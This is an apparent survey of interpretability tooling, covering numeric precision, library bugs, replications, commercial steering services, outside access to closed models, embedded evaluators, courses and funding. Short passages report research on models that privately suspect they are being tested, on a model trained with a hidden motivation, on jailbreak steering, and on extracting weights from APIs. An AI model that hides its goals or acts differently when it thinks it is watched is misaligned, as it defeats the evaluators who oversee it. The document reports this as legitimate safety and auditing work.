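This rounding matters most for patching when the effect is small. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart. In the Eiffel Tower example, the patched logits of 12.4 and 12.6 would become 12.375 and 12.625, and the score would fall only from 0.35 to 0.34. But if a head changes the logit difference by 0.02, the rounded logits would show either no change or a change of at least 0.0625, about three times the true effect. In a test of all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest heads would still stand out, but the ranking of the weak ones could largely reflect rounding error. That is a problem for methods that build a circuit by discarding everything below a threshold. Averaging over many prompts or running the model in 32 bits reduces the error.

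Even 32-bit numbers can be too imprecise to represent very small changes. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* checked gradients by changing activations slightly and measuring the effect on the output. The check needed 64-bit numbers because the activations in GPT-2's late layers are so large. Near 3,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00024 apart, so adding 0.0001 has no effect.

### Different attention kernels

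An attention kernel is the GPU code that computes the attention step. PyTorch's SDPA, one of the faster alternatives to the "eager" kernel, may add the numbers in a different order. TransformerLens gives the largest differences it normally finds between its own outputs and Hugging Face's:

| Precision | Kernel | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Eager | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit | SDPA | Below 0.0005 |
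| bfloat16 | Eager | Below 0.01 |

The bfloat16 limit can't apply to large logits, because two different bfloat16 numbers near 12 are at least 0.0625 apart.

Some differences between kernels come from bugs rather than ordinary rounding. Hugging Face's release notes, *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, list a fix for a precision problem with SDPA in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles text and images. The kernel can also change without the user choosing to change it. According to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*, asking for attention weights switches the model to the eager kernel. A run that records attention weights may therefore give slightly different outputs from one that doesn't.

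TransformerLens recommends running both versions of the model in 64-bit precision to tell rounding errors from bugs. A 64-bit number has 29 more significant binary digits than a 32-bit one, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about $2^{29}$, or 500 million. If the difference between the two versions shrinks by roughly that much, rounding caused it, but if it stays the same size, the code has a bug.

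### How transformers 4.54 broke old indexing code

The wrappers described earlier all rely on Hugging Face's model code, so a change there can affect any of them. Before version 4.54 of transformers, released in July 2025, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple (a Python list of fixed length) with the residual stream as its first item, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get it. Dumas reports that these layers have returned the residual stream tensor directly since version 4.54. `output[0]` still runs, but it now selects only the first prompt, as in the earlier GPT-2 example.

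For eight prompts of 20 tokens each and a stream 4,096 numbers wide, the same expressions give:

| Expression | Before 4.54 | Since 4.54 |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | 8 × 20 × 4,096, the stream for every prompt | 20 × 4,096, the stream for the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | 8 × 4,096, the last token of every prompt | 20 numbers, the last entry of each token's vector in the first prompt |
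| `output[0].mean(dim=0)` | 20 × 4,096, an average over prompts | 4,096 numbers, an average over the first prompt's tokens |

Now suppose a researcher steers the model by adding a direction `v` to the stream:

```python
output[0][:] += v
```

This line used to steer all eight prompts but now steers only the first. If steering raises a score by 0.8 on each prompt it reaches, the average gain over the batch falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the researcher may conclude that the direction has little effect. Testing the line on a single prompt would not reveal the fault, because the batch then contains only the first prompt. Someone who wrote the line in a slightly different style, with an extra colon (`output[0][:, -1, :]`), would have got an error message, because the new array has only two dimensions.

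The Hugging Face release notes do not include this change among their six breaking changes. The closest entry is a paragraph under "Refactors" about moving the code that collects attention weights and hidden states out of the models. Hugging Face's *Model output tracing* describes how a later version of that code collects these values with hooks, so the layers no longer have to return them and presumably had no more need for the tuple. In the earlier version, two threads running the same model at once interfered with each other, which made the collected outputs unreliable. Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation* fixed this in February by switching to hooks.

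Dumas writes that the change in return values caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't name the experiments, so its effect on published results is unknown. The same kind of change caused an obvious failure in an example in Nvidia's Transformer Engine. The example replaced Llama's layers with faster ones that still returned tuples, and Hugging Face's code stopped with an `AttributeError`. sbhavani (2026) dates the change to Transformers 4.57 in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, but reports testing only 4.57.3.

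Model families may also have changed at different times. In April 2026, NDIF's guide to nnsight still used `.output[0]` to get the whole stream from GPT-2. If the guide was up to date, the same line was correct for GPT-2 and wrong for Llama at that time.

Version 5 introduced a similar problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's text and image code still accepted the `output_hidden_states` option but ignored it, as yukiu00 (2026) reported to Hugging Face in February.

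### What automatic checks can catch

TransformerLens tests an adapter in stages. It compares the outputs with Hugging Face's, checks that hooks run and gradients flow, tests the weight processing, and then assesses generated text. If the outputs differ, the project advises contributors to turn off weight processing, start with a single token, and find the first layer where the two versions disagree. This method works well for finding errors such as a missing soft cap.

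Comparing outputs with Hugging Face's model can't detect mistakes in that model. The comparison also uses the eager kernel, because faster kernels can hide bugs, so it doesn't test the kernels many people use. Matching outputs also don't prove that every hook point returns the value its name suggests. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*, some architectures skip stages that don't suit them; state-space models, for example, have no ordinary attention. A model can be supported without being verified, so it's worth checking the public table in TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, which shows each model's status and the date of its last check. Text quality is tested only in English.

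nnterp runs its checks each time a user loads a model. It tests that layer outputs have the shape prompts × tokens × width, that attention weights sum to one, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers has the expected effect on later values. Dumas reports that these checks caught the 4.54 problem on the first day. They protect code that uses nnterp's own names, such as `layers_output[5]`, but a script that still reads nnsight's `.output[0]` gets the wrong slice. They also can't distinguish two arrays of the same shape, such as the stream before a layer and the stream after it, and a prompt without its start token would pass.

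nnterp's documentation adds that a model may modify its attention weights after the point where nnterp reads them. Users can print the surrounding source code to check. nnterp also warns them if nobody has tested it with their installed versions of nnsight and transformers. Anyone who turns off automatic loading of the weights skips some of the tests.

Lin checked interp-engine's outputs on more than 50 models against those of Hugging Face's code and other interpretability engines. The comparisons exposed several incorrect outputs in the other engines, which the Neuronpedia team helped to fix. This is good evidence that tests within one project miss real errors. But Lin didn't name the engines or the errors in the announcement, so users can't tell from it whether their results were affected. Comparing engines also doesn't show which one is wrong when their outputs differ, and it misses mistakes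 they share. The comparison scripts are public, so users can rerun them after an update.

Researchers can add a quick test by running a patch whose result they know in advance. If they restore the clean residual stream after the last layer at the last token, the patching score must be one, apart from rounding. An indexing error will usually give another value.

### Rerunning published studies

Even when every activation is correct, repeating a whole study means joining many steps, often from several libraries. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that treats each step as a block with named inputs and outputs. One block might record activations, the next choose attention heads, and a third patch them. Before each block runs, MURANO checks that its inputs exist and have the declared type, but it doesn't check the type of the block's outputs. It also uses one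 format for the address of a component. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the queries of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. MURANO reads models through nnterp and nnsight, so it inherits any errors in them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues first repeated parts of a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who had found a circuit for the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou's group replaced each head's output at the last token with its value from a corrupted prompt. Replacing the outputs of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had called name movers caused the three largest drops in the logit difference, and replacing those of the two heads they had found to work against the correct answer caused the two largest rises.

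Another result, on S-inhibition heads, held only partly. Wang and colleagues had described these heads as keeping the name movers from attending to the repeated name. When Bayat Makou and colleagues patched the heads' effect on the name movers' queries, the logit difference fell by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for two name movers, but rose by 4.9% for the third. Replacing the outputs of all three name movers with their averages barely changed the logit difference, from 3.484 to 3.520, so this test doesn't show that the model needs them. This may be because other heads take over, as Wang and colleagues had observed in their own study.

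The second reproduction was of a 2024 study in which Marks and Tegmark identified a direction in LLaMA-2-13B that separates true from false statements. The score is the share of the gap between the model's ratings of true and false statements that the direction can close. MURANO's scores were 0.88 for adding the direction to false statements and 0.98 for subtracting it from true ones, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. Probe accuracy matched less well, differing by 10.5 percentage points in the worst of 24 comparisons.

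These reproductions support the main claims they tested, but cover only selected results with fixed prompts and settings. MURANO also made the code shorter, using 17 statements to test every attention head, compared with 35 in nnsight. Shorter code leaves fewer places for mistakes, although Bayat Makou and colleagues did not measure error rates and say that their case studies don't directly evaluate reproducibility.

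MechInterp-Replication, a project by Zach Goldfine that Lin and colleagues announced in April 2026, uses coding agents to replicate papers. A user names a paper and a model, and an agent runs the experiment and submits the results to a shared repository. Goldfine's first draft replication tested an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts in six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues still wanted the project to produce reusable code, cover larger models, and compare its replications with ones done by hand. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a replication failed because of a problem in the paper or a mistake by the agent.

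No one seems to have rerun a representative sample of interpretability papers and counted how many results held up, so the field's overall replication rate is unknown.

### Testing a finding on another model

A finding can fail on a different model even when its code reruns perfectly on the original. For circuits, it isn't obvious what would count as a successful replication. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks when two models can be said to have the same circuit. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has no natural counterpart in Llama, so researchers have to look for heads that behave similarly or for the same overall algorithm. Researchers who accept any similar algorithm will report more successes than those who also require similar heads.

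The failed GPT-2 replication of the Jacobian lens mentioned above used code that the researcher had rewritten after PyTorch stopped supporting older Macs. In the researcher's checks, the lens's output matched the logit lens exactly, as it should, when its matrix was set to leave activations unchanged, and the gradients agreed with measured changes to within about one part in a million. A coding error in those steps is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure. The replication on Qwen described earlier succeeded, so the result may depend on the model, but differences in prompts or scoring could also explain the difference.

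*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports a failed replication on a much larger model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had added concept directions to the activations of Claude models and found that the models could sometimes notice and name the concept. Llama never did so in 400 trials. If the trials were independent, a true success rate above about 0.75% is unlikely. Trying four layers and a range of strengths didn't help.

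The post tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training at the scale of its largest models. Claude's size or a difference in the experimental setup could also account for the gap. Running the same code on Claude would test whether the setup explains it, but outside researchers can't do that without access to Claude's activations.

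## Commercial tools and outside access to closed models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an activation experiment on Claude, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret. Most of the strongest models are also closed. Companies such as Goodfire have sold access to the internals of open-weight models, which saves customers from building their own tools. Access to a closed model's internals depends on its developer, and developers have so far shared outputs and documents much more readily than activations.

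### Goodfire's Llama preview

In September 2024, Goodfire opened a chat page where visitors could change the features of Llama 3 8B while it answered. *Understanding and steering Llama 3* (McGrath, 2024) explains that Goodfire found these features by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 19, using text from LMSYS-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Claude then labeled each feature using examples from across that feature's whole range of activations.

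When a visitor changed feature $i$ from its current value $f_i$ to a new value $\tilde f_i$, the software decoded the altered list and added back the reconstruction error $\epsilon$, much as circuit-tracer does with its error nodes:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{decode}(\tilde f) + \epsilon = x + (\tilde f_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction. If the activation is $(3, 1)$, the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the visitor raises the feature from 2 to 5, the new activation is $(3, 1) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 3.4)$. Setting a feature's value differs from adding a fixed amount of its direction, because the activation doesn't change at a token where the feature is already at 5.

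The page used a gradient to suggest which features to change. It measured how much each feature raised a chosen word's logit relative to the average logit, then summed the result over all token positions. Subtracting the average excludes features that raise every word's logit together.

Turning a behaviour on usually took one feature, but suppressing a behaviour often took several. McGrath suggests that later layers may restore a missing signal. Some features had little effect despite looking much like others that worked well. The labels were weakest for many of the most influential features. These tend to be active on punctuation and special tokens, so Claude described the token and missed the information stored there. This makes the features hard to find by searching the labels.

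### Ember and Silico

Ember, which Goodfire launched in December 2024, offered the same kind of control through an API for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers searched for features by description, set their values, and then requested text as they would from any other chat service. An Auto Steer mode chose features and strengths from a short prompt. Developers could also steer conditionally, for example by raising a refusal feature only when the model's activations matched a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. Goodfire reports that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks from the StrongREJECT dataset without reducing its performance or speed.

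In its other demonstration, a decision tree using three features, including "business expansion", classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy. This result is harder to judge because Goodfire gives no figure for a simple word-count classifier on the same text. In AxBench, such a classifier detected concepts better than SAE features chosen by label.

According to *Our approach to safety*, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour from the dictionary it offered users, though safety researchers could ask for them. In January 2025 Goodfire released the autoencoders for both Llama models, so researchers with enough GPUs could read or set the models' features without the API.

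Ember appears to have ended as a public product. In April 2025 Goodfire said it had grown into a general platform, with the Llama service as an early application. The company's site now promotes Silico, which is available on request, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. Customers use Silico to study and debug their own models, and an AI agent plans and runs the experiments. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that companies pay $1,000 per seat per month, and that research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures.

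The change came as Goodfire raised much more money. It announced a $50 million funding round in April 2025. In February 2026 it announced another, which raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. The same day, McGrath published an essay on "intentional design", which means using interpretability to guide training. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* now presents this as the company's aim. Investors may have pushed Goodfire towards paying customers, but the timing alone doesn't show this, since the Japanese company Rakuten was already using Ember in 2024.

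Goodfire still publishes methods and results, including its account of the Kimi harvest, but Silico is private. Neuronpedia's free API is the closest live service for researchers who want to set features in a hosted open model.

### Levels of access to a closed model

Developers of closed models can offer several kinds of access, and each permits different methods:

| Access | What the researcher receives | What it permits |
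|---|---|---|
| Text | Answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Behavioural tests only |
| Output probabilities | Scores for some or all possible next tokens | Measuring small changes in preference between words |
| Fine-tuning | A version trained on the researcher's examples | Testing for hidden abilities, still through outputs |
| Reading activations | Internal vectors on chosen prompts | Probes, training sparse dictionaries |
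| Changing activations | Control over those vectors during a run | Ablation, activation patching, steering |
| Gradients | Sensitivity of an output to each activation | Fast estimates of patching effects |
| Weights | The parameters themselves | All of these, plus direct analysis of the weights |

Besides activations, the logit lens needs the unembedding matrix, and attribution graphs need gradients and trained transcoders.

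Output probabilities are more useful than they look. The softmax divides every word's score by the same total, so that total cancels when one compares two words:

$$\log p_{\text{Paris}} - \log p_{\text{Rome}} = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$$

A researcher can therefore compute the logit difference used in the Eiffel Tower example without seeing the logits, if the service reports both words. Comparing this difference across prompts shows how a change to the prompt affects the answer, but not which head or layer carries the effect.

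The levels of access don't follow a strict order. A company can sell fine-tuning while hiding output probabilities, or run a researcher's probe on its own servers and return only the result.

### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors with access to weights, activations and gradients can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. For example, an auditor looking for a prompt that makes a model misbehave can use gradients to decide which words to change, while an auditor with only text has to use trial and error. The paper also argues for access to documentation, training data and internal test results, which helps auditors decide where to look. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that took part in the work, adds in a post of the same title that inside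 access can help explain why a model behaves as it does.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends the more modest position that text access should be the minimum. It points out that text-based tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks and show how the system would behave in use.

That last point is weaker for a model that can recognise a test. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement of natural language autoencoders reports an experiment on whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of its activations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. These percentages are rough because the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, can invent details. Such errors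 are less likely to explain the contrast between tests and ordinary use, though coding problems and everyday conversations also differ in content.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors who used the natural language descriptions, without access to the training data, identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the descriptions succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

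A May 2026 entry in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* concludes that evaluators need white-box access to detect awareness a model doesn't verbalize. They might then steer the model against that awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. The strongest such evidence on Claude so far comes from Anthropic's own staff, and outsiders can try the method only on open models.

### Reasons for refusing

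Companies worry most about theft, and some forms of internal access do come close to giving away the weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, $Y = XW$. Someone who can read both $X$ and $Y$ for enough tokens can solve for the weights:

$$W = X^{-1}Y$$

For example, if a layer with two inputs and one output turns $(1, 0)$ into 3 and $(1, 1)$ into 7, its weights must be 3 and 4. For a layer with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 independent vectors are enough in exact arithmetic, and one long prompt supplies about that many. Rounding would make the recovered weights inexact, but more tokens would reduce the error. A service that lets users read every hook point is therefore much riskier than one that shows only the residual stream at a single layer.

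*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that output probabilities can reveal some of a model's weights. Each list of logits is the final residual stream vector multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so the lists vary in only as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions. From enough of these lists, the researchers recovered the unembedding matrices of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. The attack revealed only this matrix and the width of the stream, not the rest of the model. OpenAI then restricted the API.

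Outside access could also expose trade secrets. Activations reveal a model's depth and width, and checkpoints or training records reveal much more. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some information about the company's safety work is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training, and some could help malicious actors.

Access to a model's internals raises fewer privacy concerns than access to usage records. If evaluators write their own prompts, the resulting activations contain nothing from other users' conversations, though the model can still reveal personal details it memorised in training. With logs of real use, both the text and any saved activations could expose what users wrote.

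Outside access also takes engineers' time, and saving activations at scale is expensive, as Goodfire's Kimi harvest showed. But a study of a few hundred prompts needs very little time or money, so neither is a good reason to refuse every request.

### Ways to limit the risk

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) recommend a research API that gives approved outsiders more access than the public gets, while the weights stay on the company's servers. NDIF already runs activation patching and gradient calculations for users who never receive the weights, so such a service is technically possible. A company with a closed model would have to be stricter. It could return the patching scores but withhold the activations, so that testing 1,024 heads would release only 1,024 numbers. These limits would rule out some research. For example,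 users can't train a sparse dictionary on patching scores, so the service would have to train the dictionary itself or let users do so on its servers.

Evaluators who work in the company's offices avoid most of these technical limits but are supervised. They use the company's computers and can speak to the people who trained the model. The company can control what they take away, but it also chooses who comes in and may have a say in what they publish.

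Secure hardware protects the data during the run. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs can keep a program's memory encrypted and produce a signed statement of which code is running. A company could use this to run an evaluator's secret test questions on its secret model without either side seeing the other's data. But the hardware doesn't check whether the results are safe to release. If the approved code prints the inputs and outputs of a linear layer, the evaluator can still solve for the layer's weights, so the two sides also have to agree on a filter for the results.

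### What outsiders had received by late 2026

Anthropic published attribution graphs from Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graphs show the inside of a commercial model in unusual detail. Readers can click through the features on prompts that Anthropic selected, such as one where the model plans a rhyme, but they can't enter a new prompt or change a feature to test an explanation. The company's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

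Government institutes have mostly tested models' outputs. In late 2024, the UK and US AI safety institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes measured how well the models answered questions and completed tasks in biology, cybersecurity and software. vLLM-Lens, the UK institute's tool for reading activations, runs on open-weight models.

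Other evaluators have received more documents and less restricted outputs. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received an unredacted copy, an internal review and written answers, and it interviewed employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a larger exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought is still an output and can omit information that the activations contain, as in Anthropic's coding test.

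### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools. METR will publish its findings, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive information.

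Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports this kind of access partly because a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, so testing only the finished model comes too late for some risks. Evaluators need earlier checkpoints and knowledge of the company's safeguards to investigate such harm, but they don't necessarily need activations.

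"Employee-like" is also a vague standard for interpretability. Many employees of an AI company have no reason to read activations, so an evaluator can't tell from the phrase whether they can run a probe or patch an attention head. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report.

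OpenAI followed in November with agreements with four organisations, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms come from that announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| Assessor | Subject | Main access | Internals in the stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
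| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Its own platform, used on OpenAI's models | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Not mentioned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A few models with raw chains of thought, transcripts | Not mentioned |

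An evaluator with access to a checkpoint may only be able to send it prompts, not inspect its weights. Goodfire is the only one of the four whose stated task is to analyse internals. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may still do good research, but the public should not treat the work as an independent audit.

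The other agreements limit publication too. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can still report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. The lab says its six-week pilot is not comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

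Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months studying training, evaluations and internal use. Within three weeks, in early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be unable to reach a firm conclusion, a concern other researchers raise in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

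### Access required by law

Under voluntary agreements, the company being assessed decides how much evaluators see. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits that discretion somewhat. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for evaluators to have appropriate access to models that pose systemic risks, but doesn't specify whether that must include activations or gradients. For monitoring after release, signatories should give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and a version with the fewest safeguards, all of which are forms of access to outputs. The AI Act gives stronger powers to the European Commission, which, when evaluating a model, can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

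*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation for the most advanced models with five elements: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development. A legal duty to admit evaluators would make it harder for a company to withdraw their access after a disagreement. Its value for interpretability would depend largely on whether the law specifically required access to activations and gradients, since a company could meet a general duty by giving evaluators documents, interviews and a chat window.

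## Teaching materials, maintainers and funding

Researchers with access to a model's internals still have to learn how to study them. Newcomers usually start with small open models and free lessons, many of them created by the developers of interpretability software. A few people do most of the maintenance on that software, often on short-term grants.

### How newcomers learn the tools

Nanda wrote TransformerLens and its demo notebooks. The main demo introduces the library, and the exploratory analysis notebook applies his usual methods to a real circuit in GPT-2 small. He explains his reasoning at each step and keeps the code generic so that readers can copy it into their own projects. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, also by Nanda, defines the field's main terms for beginners.

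ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but offers no stipend. In the week on transformers and interpretability, participants build their own GPT-2 and then use TransformerLens to reproduce published results. Anyone can work through the exercises online, and TARA, a 14-week part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region, uses them as its curriculum.

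ARENA introduces nnsight through exercises on function vectors, activations that represent a task such as "give the opposite of this word". Students extract a vector from one run, patch it into another, and then rewrite their code to do both in a single pass. Northeastern University, where nnsight's developers work, has its own course, which covers the logit lens in Week 1 and assigns the primer by Ferrando and colleagues that week.

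Some learners go on to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs them with mentors from AI companies and other organisations. In autumn 2026 it lasted ten weeks and paid each fellow $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Joseph Bloom trained SAEs on GPT-2 small while at MATS, put about 295,000 of their features on Neuronpedia, and later created SAELens. Anthropic runs a similar programme. The company says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from it, and that the results include open-source circuit tracing.

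### The John and Mary exercise

One ARENA exercise takes students through the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the John and Mary task. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, says he started from Nanda's exploratory notebook and then replicated their paper himself.

Students first measure how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the person given the drink. They split this logit difference into contributions from individual heads and find that a few late heads account for most of it. An attention display shows these heads attending to "Mary". The students then patch in activations from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink and find earlier heads that also matter.

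McDougall next covers path patching, which changes the signal along one route through the model and leaves the others unchanged. The first and simplest case is the route from one attention head directly to the final residual stream. The student replaces that head's output with its value from the other prompt and keeps every other head's output at its original value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head's output adds 2.0 to the logit difference on the original prompt and subtracts 1.0 on the other prompt. If we ignore the MLPs, path patching then lowers the difference by 3.0. Ordinary activation patching lets later heads react. If they offset 1.8 of that drop, the difference falls by only 1.2, and the head looks less important than it is.

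Harder versions follow the route from one head to another. At the end, students combine them in a function that reproduces a bar chart from the original paper. The chart tests whether the circuit needs each head. McDougall wrote hints for the places where he got stuck, and he prefers to end each section with a plot or model output instead of a passed test.

The exercise trains students to write hooks and to use an intervention to test a guess they made from an attention display. It gives less practice in choosing a behaviour to study or designing the prompts, because the circuit is already known. ARENA participants can practise both in the last week, when they carry out their own projects.

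### What happened to the learners

In ARENA's summer 2026 round, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Participants rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at an average of 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it, according to ARENA. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Participants in the January round reported larger gains, to 7.0 and 8.7, from almost the same starting points (ARENA). These are all self-ratings, and ARENA did not report test results. Several people in the summer round said that they or others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

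Participants in the summer round estimated that learning that week's material on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks, compared with 3.2 weeks in the January round and 3.5 in the round before that. Better AI help for people studying alone may be one reason for the drop, but the cohorts also differed.

The career figures are weak evidence of the course's effect. Six of the 26 participants finished with a full-time job in AI safety lined up, but all six had their offers before the course began. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted directly from attending. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, and ARENA has enough applicants to do this.

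Data on other programmes' graduates have similar gaps. TARA tracked only 15 graduates from 2025, a very small sample, and reports that nine found a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that answering was voluntary and that successful alumni were more likely to respond. An earlier survey by MATS lists three alumni working on AI capabilities, two of them on pretraining at Anthropic.

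There seem to be no published figures for how many people finish the demo notebooks or ARENA's exercises on their own, or how many of them later publish interpretability research. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, the learner ziyuewang25 reports spending about eight hours on an induction head exercise, mostly on ARENA's material.

### TransformerLens and its maintainers

Bryce Meyer took over TransformerLens in April 2024, after Bloom asked if he was interested. Meyer had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer but no research background, and he worked on the library part time. In his first month he cleared the backlog of pull requests (proposed changes to the code), many of which had waited a long time, and merged about 30 from around 20 people. He also split up a file of almost 3,000 lines with 18 interdependent classes. Users rarely notice such work, but it makes later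 changes easier.

In 2025 Meyer asked for $13,000 on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, to build what became TransformerBridge. The money would cover two months, with $10,000 for himself and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid the $13,000 and declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and his own projects would benefit.

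According to a supporter's comment on the grant page, more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens by then, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. The library is therefore widely used, though some of those repositories may be finished experiments or course exercises.

Meyer later found funding for full-time work until the end of 2025, but then needed to step back. Jonah Larson, an engineer who had worked with him at a previous job, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released version 3.0 two months later. Larson credits Meyer with much of its design and with helping him finish it. The last two handovers both depended on personal contacts, and the second went smoothly partly because Larson had already been contributing for several months.

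### Grants and what they leave uncovered

The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million award to Northeastern University for NDIF. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028 and averages $187,500 a month, about 29 times the monthly rate of Meyer's grant, but it has to pay for much more. NDIF lists three software engineers, an outreach manager and five professors. The project also plans online lessons and workshops with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

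The foundation releases the money in stages. By August 2025 it had committed $6.19 million, up from $1.61 million at the start, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NDIF can plan years ahead, which Meyer could not, but it will need another source of money after April 2028. It also relies on the University of Illinois for its GPUs.

In early 2024 Johnny Lin was working more than 70 hours a week on Neuronpedia and doing all the coding, design and support himself. His grants ran out on 9 February, and he paid the bills with his own money. Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders* lists a one-year budget of $250,000, including about $90,000 for taxes and $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers.

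The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for AI safety work, supported the site soon afterwards. Lin also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, AISTOF and OpenAI's former Superalignment team, without giving amounts. Having several donors protects the site if one withdraws, though its staff have to keep applying for funding.

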